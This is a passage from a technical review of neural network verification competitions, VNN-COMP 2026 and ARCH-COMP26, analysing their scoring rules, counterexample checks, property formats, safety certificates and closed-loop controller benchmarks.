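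The organizers run all tools themselves on rented cloud computers. Each team picks one of three machines that cost the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU), while the other two have fewer processors and a GPU. In 2026, ten tools ran on the newer GPU machine and three on the one without a GPU. Equal cost is a reasonable definition of fairness, but it means the results depend on both the tool and its machine. The organizers also measure each tool's startup time, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, and adjust the time limits accordingly. This adjustment matters for a benchmark such as safeNLP, which allows only 20 seconds per instance.

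A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the tool developers vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does. The vote keeps the main ranking free of problems that few tools can read, but it also lets participants choose the problems they are scored on. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which won, had proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks.

An overview table in the 2026 report labels seven of those 24 benchmarks as extended, including LSNC-ReLU, but the statistics and results both place them in the regular track. The winner's score of 2,344 points supports this, because each benchmark is worth at most 100 points and the other 17 could yield only 1,700.

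### What an answer is worth

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points, and no answer earns nothing. Speed doesn't matter within the time limit. If a tool's answer is right with probability *p*, giving it earns on average

10*p* − 150(1 − *p*)

points, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9375. A tool that is less certain does better to return "unknown". This is a sensible incentive for verifiers, since an engineer may rely on a false proof but not on a missing one.

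The organizers then divide a tool's points on each benchmark by those of the best tool, multiply by 100, and add up the results. This gives every benchmark the same weight. Without this step, safeNLP would make up almost a third of the ranking, because it has 1,080 instances. However, a single instance can count 90 times as much on one benchmark as on another. The table assumes that the best tool solves every instance.

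| | cersyve | safeNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 12 | 1,080 |
| Value of one correct answer in the final score | 8.3 | 0.09 |
| Points with one wrong answer and the rest correct | 110 − 150 = −40 | 10,790 − 150 = 10,640 |
| Final score in that case | 0 | 98.5 |

One mistake on cersyve thus wipes out the points from eleven correct answers. A negative total counts as zero, which the results show although the written rules do not mention it. On cersyve, the tool nnenum gave three correct answers and one wrong answer, for a total of −120 points, and its score was 0. Once a tool's total on a benchmark is negative, further mistakes there do not lower its score. Agate reached −97,530 points on safeNLP and also scored 0, the same as if it had not taken part.

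Dividing by the best result also makes scores depend on who else takes part. On ViT, a benchmark of image classifiers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 123, so its score fell to 61.5. A tool can score 100 without solving every instance, as the best tool on traffic sign recognition did with 36 of 45.

ACT's 200 proofs may be a real advance, but the competition cannot confirm them because the organizers usually do not know the correct answers. They treat a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The proposers of ViT had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

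"Correct" therefore often means "not contradicted". For example, SobolBox tries many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and can report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but they still earned points on 204 instances and helped SobolBox get a full score on LinearizeNN.

### Why the inputs no longer have a tolerance

A counterexample settles a disagreement between tools, so the organizers need a rule for accepting one. Choosing this rule is difficult because the same network can produce slightly different outputs in different software. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it missed the conditions in the file by no more than a small tolerance.

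Suppose a network computes *y* = 2*x* for inputs from 0 to 1, and the property is that *y* stays below 2.00005. The largest possible output is 2, so the property holds and a verifier can prove it. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, another tool could submit *x* = 1.0001, where *y* = 2.0002. The organizers would have to accept both the proof and the counterexample, because the tolerance in effect enlarges the input range for the counterexample but not for the proof.

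Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the file exactly. The organizers run the network on it with fixed software versions and check the output. If the output also satisfies the file exactly, the counterexample is valid, and every tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but the other tools lose nothing.

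This solves only part of the problem. In the example, *x* = 1.0001 is no longer allowed, but *x* = 1 gives *y* = 2, which is 0.00005 short of a violation. Both *x* = 1 and the proof would earn full points.

Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. An adaptive cruise control benchmark in the extended track has 50 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them, while PyRAT and another tool, vibecheck, each reported violations on 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, α,β-CROWN must have disagreed with each of the others on at least one instance, yet none of the three lost points. Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise and acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary still depend on numerical details. A designer who knows roughly how large a network's output can get should therefore keep thresholds well away from that value.

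### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, describe a new version of the property format. Version 1.0 had no official grammar, so different tools accepted slightly different files. It also assumed a single network with one input and one output, and did not define which kind of numbers the tool should calculate with. The new version lifts these restrictions, which allows new questions about decision makers:

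| New in version 2.0 | Example |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one network | Does the car ever brake less when only the obstacle moves closer? |
| Two networks with the same structure but different weights | Does a retrained controller ever steer very differently from the old one? |
| Several inputs and outputs | What happens for any camera image in a given set, combined with any speed in a given range? |
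| Conditions on hidden layers | Can the car accelerate while an internal signal for "obstacle" is high? |
| Declared number types | Does the property hold in 32-bit arithmetic? |

Proposers used to work around the limit of one network by merging several networks into a single file. As Roy and colleagues point out, the tools then verified a different file from the one engineers would deploy. Merging also kept tools from reusing results from one copy of a network on another copy.

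The number types address the rounding problem that Szász and colleagues raised. In version 2.0, someone writing a property can declare the type "real" to permit exact arithmetic, accepting that the result may be wrong for the deployed network.

Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express properties with linear arithmetic, whereas Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. Both may be right, because version 1.0 had no official grammar, so what a file could contain depended on the tool. The proposers of LinearizeNN did add extra layers to their network to get around the restriction Ladner and colleagues describe. Version 2.0 offers addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine or cosine, so a property file still cannot express the motion of a pendulum.

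In principle, multiple copies of a network can also express closed-loop properties. If a vehicle moves according to linear equations, the file can declare one copy of the controller for each time step and require each later copy's input to equal the state that results from the previous copy's output. Like bounded model checking, this approach only suits short horizons.

All 24 regular benchmarks came in both versions, but four of the six extended benchmarks came only in version 2.0. On each of those four, two to five of the 13 tools scored points. One of the four tests whether ACAS Xu networks respond monotonically. All 50 of its properties turned out to be false, so it tested whether tools could find counterexamples but not whether they could prove that a property holds.

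### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the situation and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 instances.

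The ACAS Xu instances once took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 within 116 seconds each, and nine of the 13 tools solved at least 95%. According to the agreed answers, the property holds in 139 instances and fails in 47. ACAS Xu is now a good check that a new tool works, but it hardly separates the best tools any more. Its networks are all the same size and it has no parameter for making them larger, so a designer cannot simply generate a harder version once tools can solve the current one.

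The properties are open-loop, so even proving all of them would not show that two aircraft never collide. The controller competition ARCH-COMP includes VerticalCAS, a closed-loop benchmark about a similar system.

### Folding a control loop into one network

Cersyve gets around the limit to single decisions with a safety certificate. This is a function *V* that assigns a number to every state *x*. The states with *V*(*x*) ≤ 0 form the certified region. Let *h*(*x*) ≤ 0 mean that the state is allowed, and let *f*(*x*) be the state one time step later if the policy is in control. The certificate is valid if two conditions hold for every state:

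- If *V*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *h*(*x*) ≤ 0.
- If *V*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *V*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ 0.

The first condition means that the certified region contains only allowed states, and the second means that the system never leaves it. A system that starts in the region therefore stays safe forever, even though the verifier checks at most one step ahead.

Suppose *x* is a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, and the car may be at most 1 metre off. The certificate is *V*(*x*) = |*x*| − 0.8. A controller that halves *x* in each step passes both conditions, because a car within 0.8 metres of the centre is within 0.4 metres one step later. A controller that oversteers and turns *x* into −1.5*x* fails. The verifier reports *x* = 0.6 as a counterexample, because the car moves from there to −0.9, which is still in the lane but outside the certified region. One step later the car would be at 1.35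 and out of its lane.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, explain how to turn each of these conditions into a question about a single network. They connect the parts into a network that takes a state *x* and outputs two numbers, *V*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) for the first condition or *V*(*x*) and *V*(*f*(*x*)) for the second. For the second condition, the network contains the policy, the equations of motion and two copies of *V*. A counterexample is a state for which the first number is at most 0 and the second is above 0. VNN-LIB 1.0 can express this question, and any tool that handles ReLU networks can try to solve it.

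A counterexample to a certificate does not prove that the policy is unsafe. If the certificate for the first car were |*x*| − 1.2, a verifier would find *x* = 1.1, which is in the certified region but outside the lane. The certificate would be wrong, but the controller would still be safe from every allowed starting point.

Certificates still need checking. Yang and colleagues examined an earlier learned certificate for a robot dog, which other researchers had used on a real robot without verifying it. They found a starting state inside the supposedly safe region from which the robot went on to violate the safety constraint.

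Their collection contains nine control tasks. The table shows how long the final verification took and what share of the safe states the certified region covers. The researchers estimated this share by simulating 100 steps from random states.

| Task | State variables | Equations of motion | Verification (seconds) | Safe states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | linear | 0.5 | 94% |
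| Pendulum | 2 | non-linear | 3.9 | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | non-linear | 11.6 | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | linear | 1.4 | 75% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | non-linear | 2.9 | 91% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | non-linear | 171.5 | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | non-linear | 48.2 | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | non-linear | 311.9 | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | linear | 5.5 | 40% |

The quadrotor and the cart with a pole both have four variables and non-linear motion, but the cart took almost 60 times as long. As in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, the number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The tasks also differ in too many ways for us to read a scaling curve from the table.

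### The price of the conversion

The method of Yang and colleagues requires every part of the combined network to be piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. Seven of the nine tasks have non-linear motion or constraints, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier then proves properties of the imitations rather than the original equations, but argue that the benchmark remains valid because the imitations can be treated as the systems under test. That is fair for comparing verifiers, but a proof about an imitation pendulum, for example, does not guarantee how a real one will behave. The researchers leave exact verification of the non-linear equations for future work.

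A more important limitation for learned decision makers is that the verifier never checks a trained policy directly, so Cersyve is mainly a test for learned certificates. In eight of the nine tasks, the policy is a simple, hand-designed linear rule. In the ninth, the robot dog, a single network imitates the dog and its learned policy together.

Time advances in fixed steps and nothing is random. To speed up verification, the researchers also trained the networks to have fewer linear pieces, so results may look better than they would on ordinarily trained networks.

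According to the competition's description, cersyve has nine tasks with two networks each, one with an early certificate and the other with a corrected certificate. That would make 18 networks, but the published statistics list only 12 networks and 12 instances. The best tools proved six properties and refuted six, which would be consistent with only six of the nine tasks being selected.

LSNC-ReLU applies a similar idea to stability. Its network includes a Lyapunov function and a controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. A Lyapunov function resembles energy in that the system settles at its target if the function's value falls at every step. Each of the 80 instances covers a randomly chosen ring of states in which this value lies between two limits. Here, too, a small ReLU network replaces the real equations of motion, which contain sines and cosines. But the controller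 is a trained neural network, so this benchmark comes closer to verifying a learned policy than cersyve does.

On LSNC-ReLU, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each solved all 80 instances, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12. NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither proved any instances, and no other tool scored. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, but vibecheck's equal result shows that it does not suit only their tool.

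### The 2026 results

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
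| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN, which a team led from the University of Illinois develops, solved 94% of the 3,373 regular instances. Nearly all of the 209 it failed to solve involve images. Both α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved every one of the 338 controller instances. The controller benchmarks can therefore no longer tell the two best tools apart, and a larger or more complex family would be more useful than more instances of the same kind.

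The column of wrong answers combines false proofs with invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its poor result to a last-minute bug that produced unusable counterexamples, so many of the 955 properties may well have been false, as the tool reported. A false proof is much more serious for an engineer than an invalid counterexample, and listing the two separately in a benchmark report would give more information about soundness.

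Most of NeuralSAT's wrong answers were on safeNLP. It answered 963 of the 1,080 instances correctly and 86 incorrectly, which gave it −3,270 points and a score of 0. SobolBox solved only 203 instances but made no mistakes, and scored 18.8. The penalty also affected the competition's winner. On the synthetic SoundnessBench, it gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one, and came second to vibecheck, which gave 53 correct answers and no wrong ones.

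An AI coding agent wrote most of Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines well-known techniques, such as propagating bounds through the network, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that may be new. Its result shows that a new verifier can nearly match one that researchers have developed over many years. But Wehbe and Bak are experts who also entered the older tool nnenum, which came eleventh, so the result doesn't show what a beginner could achieve with the same agent. The lack of wrong answers is encouraging, but many of Vibecheck's proofs count as correct only because nobody refuted them.

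### Tuning and progress between years

Developers may choose different settings for each benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, they had to choose them before the organizers published the final test sets. NNV's developers write that they adapt their method to the benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning.

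On the VNN-COMP website, the organizers ask proposers for a way to generate instances from a random seed. They can then use a new seed to draw instances that no developer has seen. This prevents tuning to individual instances but not to a benchmark as a whole, and it doesn't help with ACAS Xu because its 186 instances are always the same. Unlike QComp, VNN-COMP has no separate run with default settings, so a new user should expect weaker results than the ranking suggests. SuperSimple, a tool that its developer deliberately kept basic, still solved 46% of the regular instances.

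Results are difficult to compare between years. Editions up to 2024 gave extra points for speed, and later ones did not. The point values were the same in 2025 and 2026, but the regular track grew from 16 to 24 benchmarks, the number of ranked tools rose from seven to 13, and the check for counterexamples became stricter. α,β-CROWN won and PyRAT came third in both years, but even these rankings depend on which other tools took part.

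For example, NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth, even though both reports list exactly the same version of its code. Unless someone copied that entry by mistake, it fell because the competitors, benchmarks and rules changed, not because the tool got worse.

Ladner and colleagues suggest adding scored benchmarks to measure progress from year to year. They also want to reduce tuning and test soundness more rigorously. In the long term, they would like tools to produce proofs that others can check, so that the competition no longer has to rely on counterexamples from competitors.

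A benchmark for tracking progress needs instances that no tool can solve yet. ACAS Xu has the advantage of staying the same, but three tools already solve all of it. Tracking progress also requires results from older tools under the current rules. These are now easier to get because the organizers have published their evaluation platform, which anyone can run on their own server. With a benchmark family of adjustable size, the organizers could add larger instances each year and run the previous winner on them too.

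## The closed-loop controller competition, ARCH-COMP

The VNN-COMP benchmarks cersyve and LSNC-ReLU check a single time step and rely on a certificate for later steps. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion, has a category in which tools follow a neural controller and its surroundings through time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which had 12 benchmarks and four tools. Of the four, CORA also competes in VNN-COMP, and CROWN-Reach extends that competition's winner, α,β-CROWN. The other two are immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, and JuliaReach, from researchers in Mexico, Uruguay and Denmark.

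The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and no system has more than 12 state variables. Most of the difficulty comes from running the network repeatedly, with each output affecting its later inputs.

### Following a set of states through time

Differential equations describe how each system moves. The controller reads the state at fixed intervals, computes an output, and holds that output until the next reading. The interval between readings is the control period. A verifier handles all permitted starting states at once:

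1. It computes a set that contains every output the network can give for the current set of states.
2. It advances the equations of motion by one control period and encloses all the states the system can pass through.
3. It compares this enclosure with the property.
4. It takes the states at the end of the period as the new current set and repeats.

The lane-keeping car from the previous section is *x* metres from the centre of its lane and may be at most 1 metre off. In this example, its sideways speed equals the network's output *u*, the network computes *u* = −*x*, and the control period is 0.5 seconds. The position changes by 0.5*u* each period, so *x* halves. The car starts between 0.4 and 0.8 metres from the centre.

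The simplest verifier stores only ranges. The output lies between −0.8 and −0.4, so the new position lies between 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The true range is 0.2 to 0.4. The verifier has paired the smallest position with the output that belongs to the largest one, a combination that never occurs. The next period starts from the inflated range and inflates it again:

| Periods | True range | Ranges only | Output stored as −*x* ± 0.04 |
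|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.18 to 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.6 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.05 to 0.1 | −0.6 to 0.75 | 0.015 to 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.025 to 0.05 | −0.975 to 1.05 | −0.0125 to 0.0875 |

After four periods the computed range extends beyond the lane, so the verifier has to return "unknown", even though every real car is within 5 centimetres of the centre.

The last column shows results for a verifier that tracks how the output depends on the position, with a small error. Here the controller shrinks old errors as fast as new ones arise, so the range stays narrow. CROWN-Reach tracks this dependence with linear bounds on the network, and CORA does so with sets that have curved boundaries. Their errors can still grow when the motion is strongly non-linear or the controller does not bring nearby states closer together.

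Another remedy is to split the starting set and analyse the pieces separately. In the example, analysing two halves gives a range of 0.1 to 0.5 after one period instead of 0 to 0.6. The computation needed rises quickly with the number of variables. CROWN-Reach split the starting set of a quadrotor benchmark into 1,024 pieces and needed 58 minutes.

Ordinary simulation rounds its numbers, so a simulated run that breaks the property does not prove that the property is false. CORA and JuliaReach therefore compute a guaranteed enclosure around the run before they report a violation.

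### A collection, not a series

The number of control steps in this table follows from the time horizon and the control period. Sasaki and colleagues do not give the size of every controller.

| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Control steps | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | Keep a safe distance |
| TORA (cart on a spring) | 4 | 3 × 20 for two of three controllers | 10 or 20 | Reach a target, or stay within limits |
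| Unicycle (simple car) | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | Reach a target |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 5 × 20, nine networks | 10 | Avoid a near-collision |
| Single pendulum | 2 | not given | 20 | Keep the angle within limits after 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | not given | 20 | Stay within limits |
| Airplane | 12 | not given | 20 | Stay within limits |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | Avoid an unsafe set |
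| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | Reach an altitude and hold it |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | Avoid an obstacle, end in the goal |
| CartPole | 4 | not given | 500 | Be balanced and centred from 8 to 10 s |

Six of the 12 problems have four state variables, but they range in difficulty from TORA, where JuliaReach verified two of the three controllers in under 0.2 seconds each, to docking, which nobody has solved. Navigation and docking both have four variables, but they differ in the network, the equations of motion, the starting set, the control period and the kind of property. A developer whose tool fails on docking therefore can't determine why by comparing the two problems.

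The two largest systems, the airplane and the quadrotor, do not form a pair either. The airplane's property is false, and JuliaReach refuted it in 1.9 seconds by starting from the highest permitted value of every variable. The quadrotor's property is true, so a tool has to prove it for the whole starting set. The airplane also has 12 variables, but setting its mass, moments of inertia and gravity all to 1 makes it less realistic.

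The next table gives the 2026 times in seconds for the three tools that modelled the control period as specified. A dash means Sasaki and colleagues list no result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 |
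| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 5.6 (refuted) | 1.2 (refuted) | 0.4 (refuted) |
| Airplane | 6.8 (refuted) | 6.1 (refuted) | 1.9 (refuted) |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown |
| Navigation, standard | 411.6 | 134.9 | unknown |
| Navigation, robust | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Docking | unknown | – | unknown |

CORA was a hundred times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor but could not settle the "less robust" double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach proved in about a minute. Nobody supplies the correct answers in advance, so it is reassuring that these three separately developed tools agree on all 14 instances where each reached a verdict, including those of TORA and VerticalCAS.

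### Two pairs of controllers

The navigation task is close to a controlled experiment because its two controllers differ only in their training. A robot has to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal area after six seconds. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and they share the starting set, obstacle, goal and control period. The standard controller learned from individual states, while the robust one learned from whole sets of states so that its training took small uncertainties into account.

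CORA needed 411.6 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one, a factor of about 180. CROWN-Reach needed only six times as long for the standard controller, splitting the starting set into 640 pieces, compared with 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust controller. The robust controller was easier to verify with every tool, but how much easier depended heavily on the tool. CORA may benefit most because members of its team developed the training method, which works with sets much as their verifier does.

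The pair has only one network per training method. On Racetrack, networks with the same training setup differed enough to hide moderate trends, so a designer would need several networks of each kind to separate the effect of the method from chance variation between training runs. The pair shows that a benchmark with fixed equations, network size and property can range from trivial to hard. The pair probably also accounts for the two navigation problems in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, which looked identical by size but took very different times.

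The double pendulum has two controllers as well, called "less robust" and "more robust". The tools proved the property for the first and refuted it for the second, which seems to turn the names upside down. But the two controllers face different tests:

| | "Less robust" controller | "More robust" controller |
|---|---|---|
| Control period | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| Time horizon | 1 s | 0.4 s |
| Permitted range for all four variables | −1.7 to 2 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
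| Starting range for all four variables | 1 to 1.3 | 1 to 1.3 |

An angle or a speed may rise 0.7 above the highest starting value under the first controller, but only 0.2 under the second. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both found their violation by starting every variable at 1.3. The "less robust" controller might also fail the stricter test, but nobody reports trying it. Running both controllers on both properties, with the same control period, would settle this and require four instances instead of two.

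### Different problems under one name

A benchmark instance should be the same problem for every tool, but in ARCH-COMP it often is not, usually because a tool cannot represent part of it.

The clearest case is immrax, which does not support holding the controller's output constant between readings and so treats the controller as reacting continuously. For the single pendulum, the angle has to lie between 0 and 1 from half a second onwards. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this, while immrax refuted it with a run from the upper corner of the starting set that arrives too late. Both verdicts can be correct, because they concern two different systems. An engineer would want to know that the property depends on how often the controller acts, but a results table with one tick and one cross suggests that a tool is wrong.

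For attitude control, where a controller turns a rigid body in space, it is unclear whether immrax verified or refuted the property. Sasaki and colleagues mark it as refuted in their table but write in their text that immrax verified it. The same contradiction appears a year earlier in the report by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, whose discussion agrees with the table and mentions a counterexample. The problem description may have caused the confusion, because it requires the system to avoid an unsafe set but then gives the aim as showing that this requirement does not hold. The three other tools all proved that the requirement holds.

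In VerticalCAS, one of nine small networks advises a pilot each second to climb, descend or do nothing, and the last advisory determines which network comes next. The pilot can usually choose among several accelerations that follow the advice. The property covers every choice, but tools that cannot track them all may assume that the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. An aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second stays clear under the first assumption but not the second, so the original property is false there. JuliaReach's result for this case is "verified" because it analysed only the middle acceleration.

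Disturbances raise a similar problem. The unicycle's equations include a small error within given limits. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the drive.

Some tools also shrink the starting set. CORA verified CartPole after reducing the range of each of the four variables to 40%, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues mark this result as verified, with an asterisk. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property for 1% of the range in each of six variables, and Sasaki and colleagues mark that result as unknown. But Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, marked the same reduced quadrotor result as verified and noted the small set beside it, so a reader who compares only the marks would conclude that JuliaReach got worse.

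The 2024 edition also included GoTube, a tool with a weaker kind of guarantee. It samples runs and encloses them with a stated confidence, in this case 90%. GoTube "verified" CartPole for the full starting set, which no other tool could do. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues called its results impressive but warned that the comparison with sound tools might be unfair.

### Three kinds of adaptive cruise control

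A benchmark's name is an even less reliable guide across publications. In ARCH-COMP's adaptive cruise control benchmark, the lead car suddenly brakes and the network sets the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, which totals about 52 metres at its initial speed. All four tools proved this, though immrax did so for the continuous version of the benchmark.

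The VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark of the same name has 50 properties of one network, with about 100 seconds for each, according to statistics from Ladner and colleagues. Tools examine only the network and do not compute a drive.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) studies a third problem, in which the lead car drives at a constant 28 metres per second and the following car starts only 3 to 10 metres behind it. The policy chooses at random between accelerating and decelerating at 1 metre per second squared, with probabilities that a network computes from the state. Safety requires only that the following car not hit the lead car.

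Because the policy is random, its safety is expressed as a probability. Bacci and Parker group similar states and compute, for each group, the lowest and highest probability with which the network picks each action. This gives an MDP with a range of probabilities for each transition. Solving it for the worst case gives an upper limit on the probability of a crash within seven steps from any permitted start. Depending on the shape and fineness of the groups, this limit lay between 0.031 and 0.62. The lowest limit took two and a half hours to compute. All these values can be correct, since each is only an upper limit.

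A car that starts 3 metres behind the lead car at 32 metres per second closes at 4 metres per second and needs a gap of 8 metres to slow to the lead car's speed. It will crash whatever the policy does, so the limit of 0.031 can hold only because the seven steps end before the collision. "Verified adaptive cruise control" may therefore refer to a proof about five seconds of driving, a statement about single outputs, or a small crash probability over a period too short for the crash to happen.

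### Docking and CartPole

Nobody has proved the docking property for the full starting set. A spacecraft approaches another one and has to obey

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2*n* × distance, with *n* = 0.001027

for 40 seconds. Both speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states is curved. Sasaki and colleagues blame this non-linear property, the only one of its kind in the competition, and consider the controller and the motion comparatively simple.

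A second likely reason for the difficulty is that the property holds at the outset with less than 2% to spare, so an enclosure that is even slightly too large makes the proof fail. At the nearest corner of the starting set, both coordinates are 70, so the distance is about 99 and the speed limit about 0.403. The fastest permitted start has a speed of 0.28 in each direction, or about 0.396 in total. With the starting speeds halved, the margin grows to about 0.2, and JuliaReach proves the property in 7.5 seconds. Another obstacle, reported by CORA's developers, is that the computed reachable set explodes over time even though simulated runs look stable. Replacing the curved limit with a separate limit for each direction, while keeping everything else the same, would show how much of the difficulty comes from the non-linear property.

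CartPole combines many control steps with a tiny target. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool has to pass through the network 500 times in ten seconds, compared with 50 times for cruise control. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that these frequent steps make the enclosures too loose. The cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular speed must also all end up within 0.001 of zero, although the first two can start 0.1 away. A version with a wider target would separate these two difficulties.

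### What a fixed suite makes visible

The 12 problems have stayed the same since 2024, and the organizers run all tools on the same type of server, so a tool's results can be compared across years. JuliaReach used the same settings for the following problems in all three years, so the changes come from its software. Times are in seconds.

| Problem | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, staying within limits | 184.3 | 232.1 | 65.6 |
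| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 1,520.1 | 2,399.2 | 824.7 |
| Single pendulum | 14.0 | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| Unicycle | 36.7 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, robust | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Sasaki and colleagues highlight the speedups of 2026, which followed a rewrite of the code that approximates the motion with polynomials. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, almost a threefold speedup. But the tool had become slower on that problem in 2025, and the speedup relative to 2024 is less than twofold. Its developers explain that changes to the programming language had slowed their old code, so part of the gain probably restored earlier speed. The problems in the last two rows took longer every year. These changes are visible only because the organizers did not replace the problems each time.

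Small differences in runtime mean less, because they can reverse from one year to the next. In 2025 CROWN-Reach verified TORA's sigmoid controller in 5.3 seconds and the tanh controller in 7.5. In 2026 the sigmoid controller took 7.1 seconds and the tanh controller 5.9, although CROWN-Reach's other results were much the same.

The organizers want to show what current tools can do, and they do not rank them. They point out that a single report cannot capture every tool's strengths and that their choice of problems is a compromise that may favour some participants. The choice of programming language also affects the running times, and the hardware may too. CROWN-Reach and immrax can use a graphics processor, but the organizers list none for their server, only a 64-core processor. A single score would have been hard to defend because the tools often solved different versions of a problem.

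Tuning is another reason for caution. CORA's developers adjusted its settings for all benchmarks. In 2024 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed an extra comparison on unseen problems without tuning, but the 2026 edition does not include one. Developers have had three years to fit their tools to the same 12 problems.

A common file format would prevent some of the misunderstandings. Networks come as ONNX files, but the equations of motion come as program code, often for MATLAB, and the properties as plain text. Even simple conversions, such as subtracting 20 from the unicycle controller's outputs, are given in the written description. For docking, different software versions did not all support the same conversions. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a counterpart to VNN-LIB, or a single file that also specifies the control period and how the controller and system connect. JANI serves a similar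 purpose for Racetrack. With such a file, a tool that cannot hold an output between readings would have to reject the instance or report that it had changed the instance.

Sound tools have settled ten of the 12 problems, counting VerticalCAS with its simplified pilots, so the suite has little room left to show further progress. Sasaki and colleagues would like larger networks, richer motion and more demanding properties. Such problems would test whether tools are getting closer to handling realistic systems, but each would again differ from the old ones in many ways at once.

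The existing problems could also become families. The tools' partial results suggest varying the size of the starting set. An organizer could issue docking with 50%, 60% and so on up to 100% of the original starting speeds, and record the largest version that each tool can prove. The time horizon could be a second parameter. Neither change requires a new network, so the scaling curve would not be affected by differences in training, which complicated the Racetrack study.

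## Test instances with known answers or chosen difficulty

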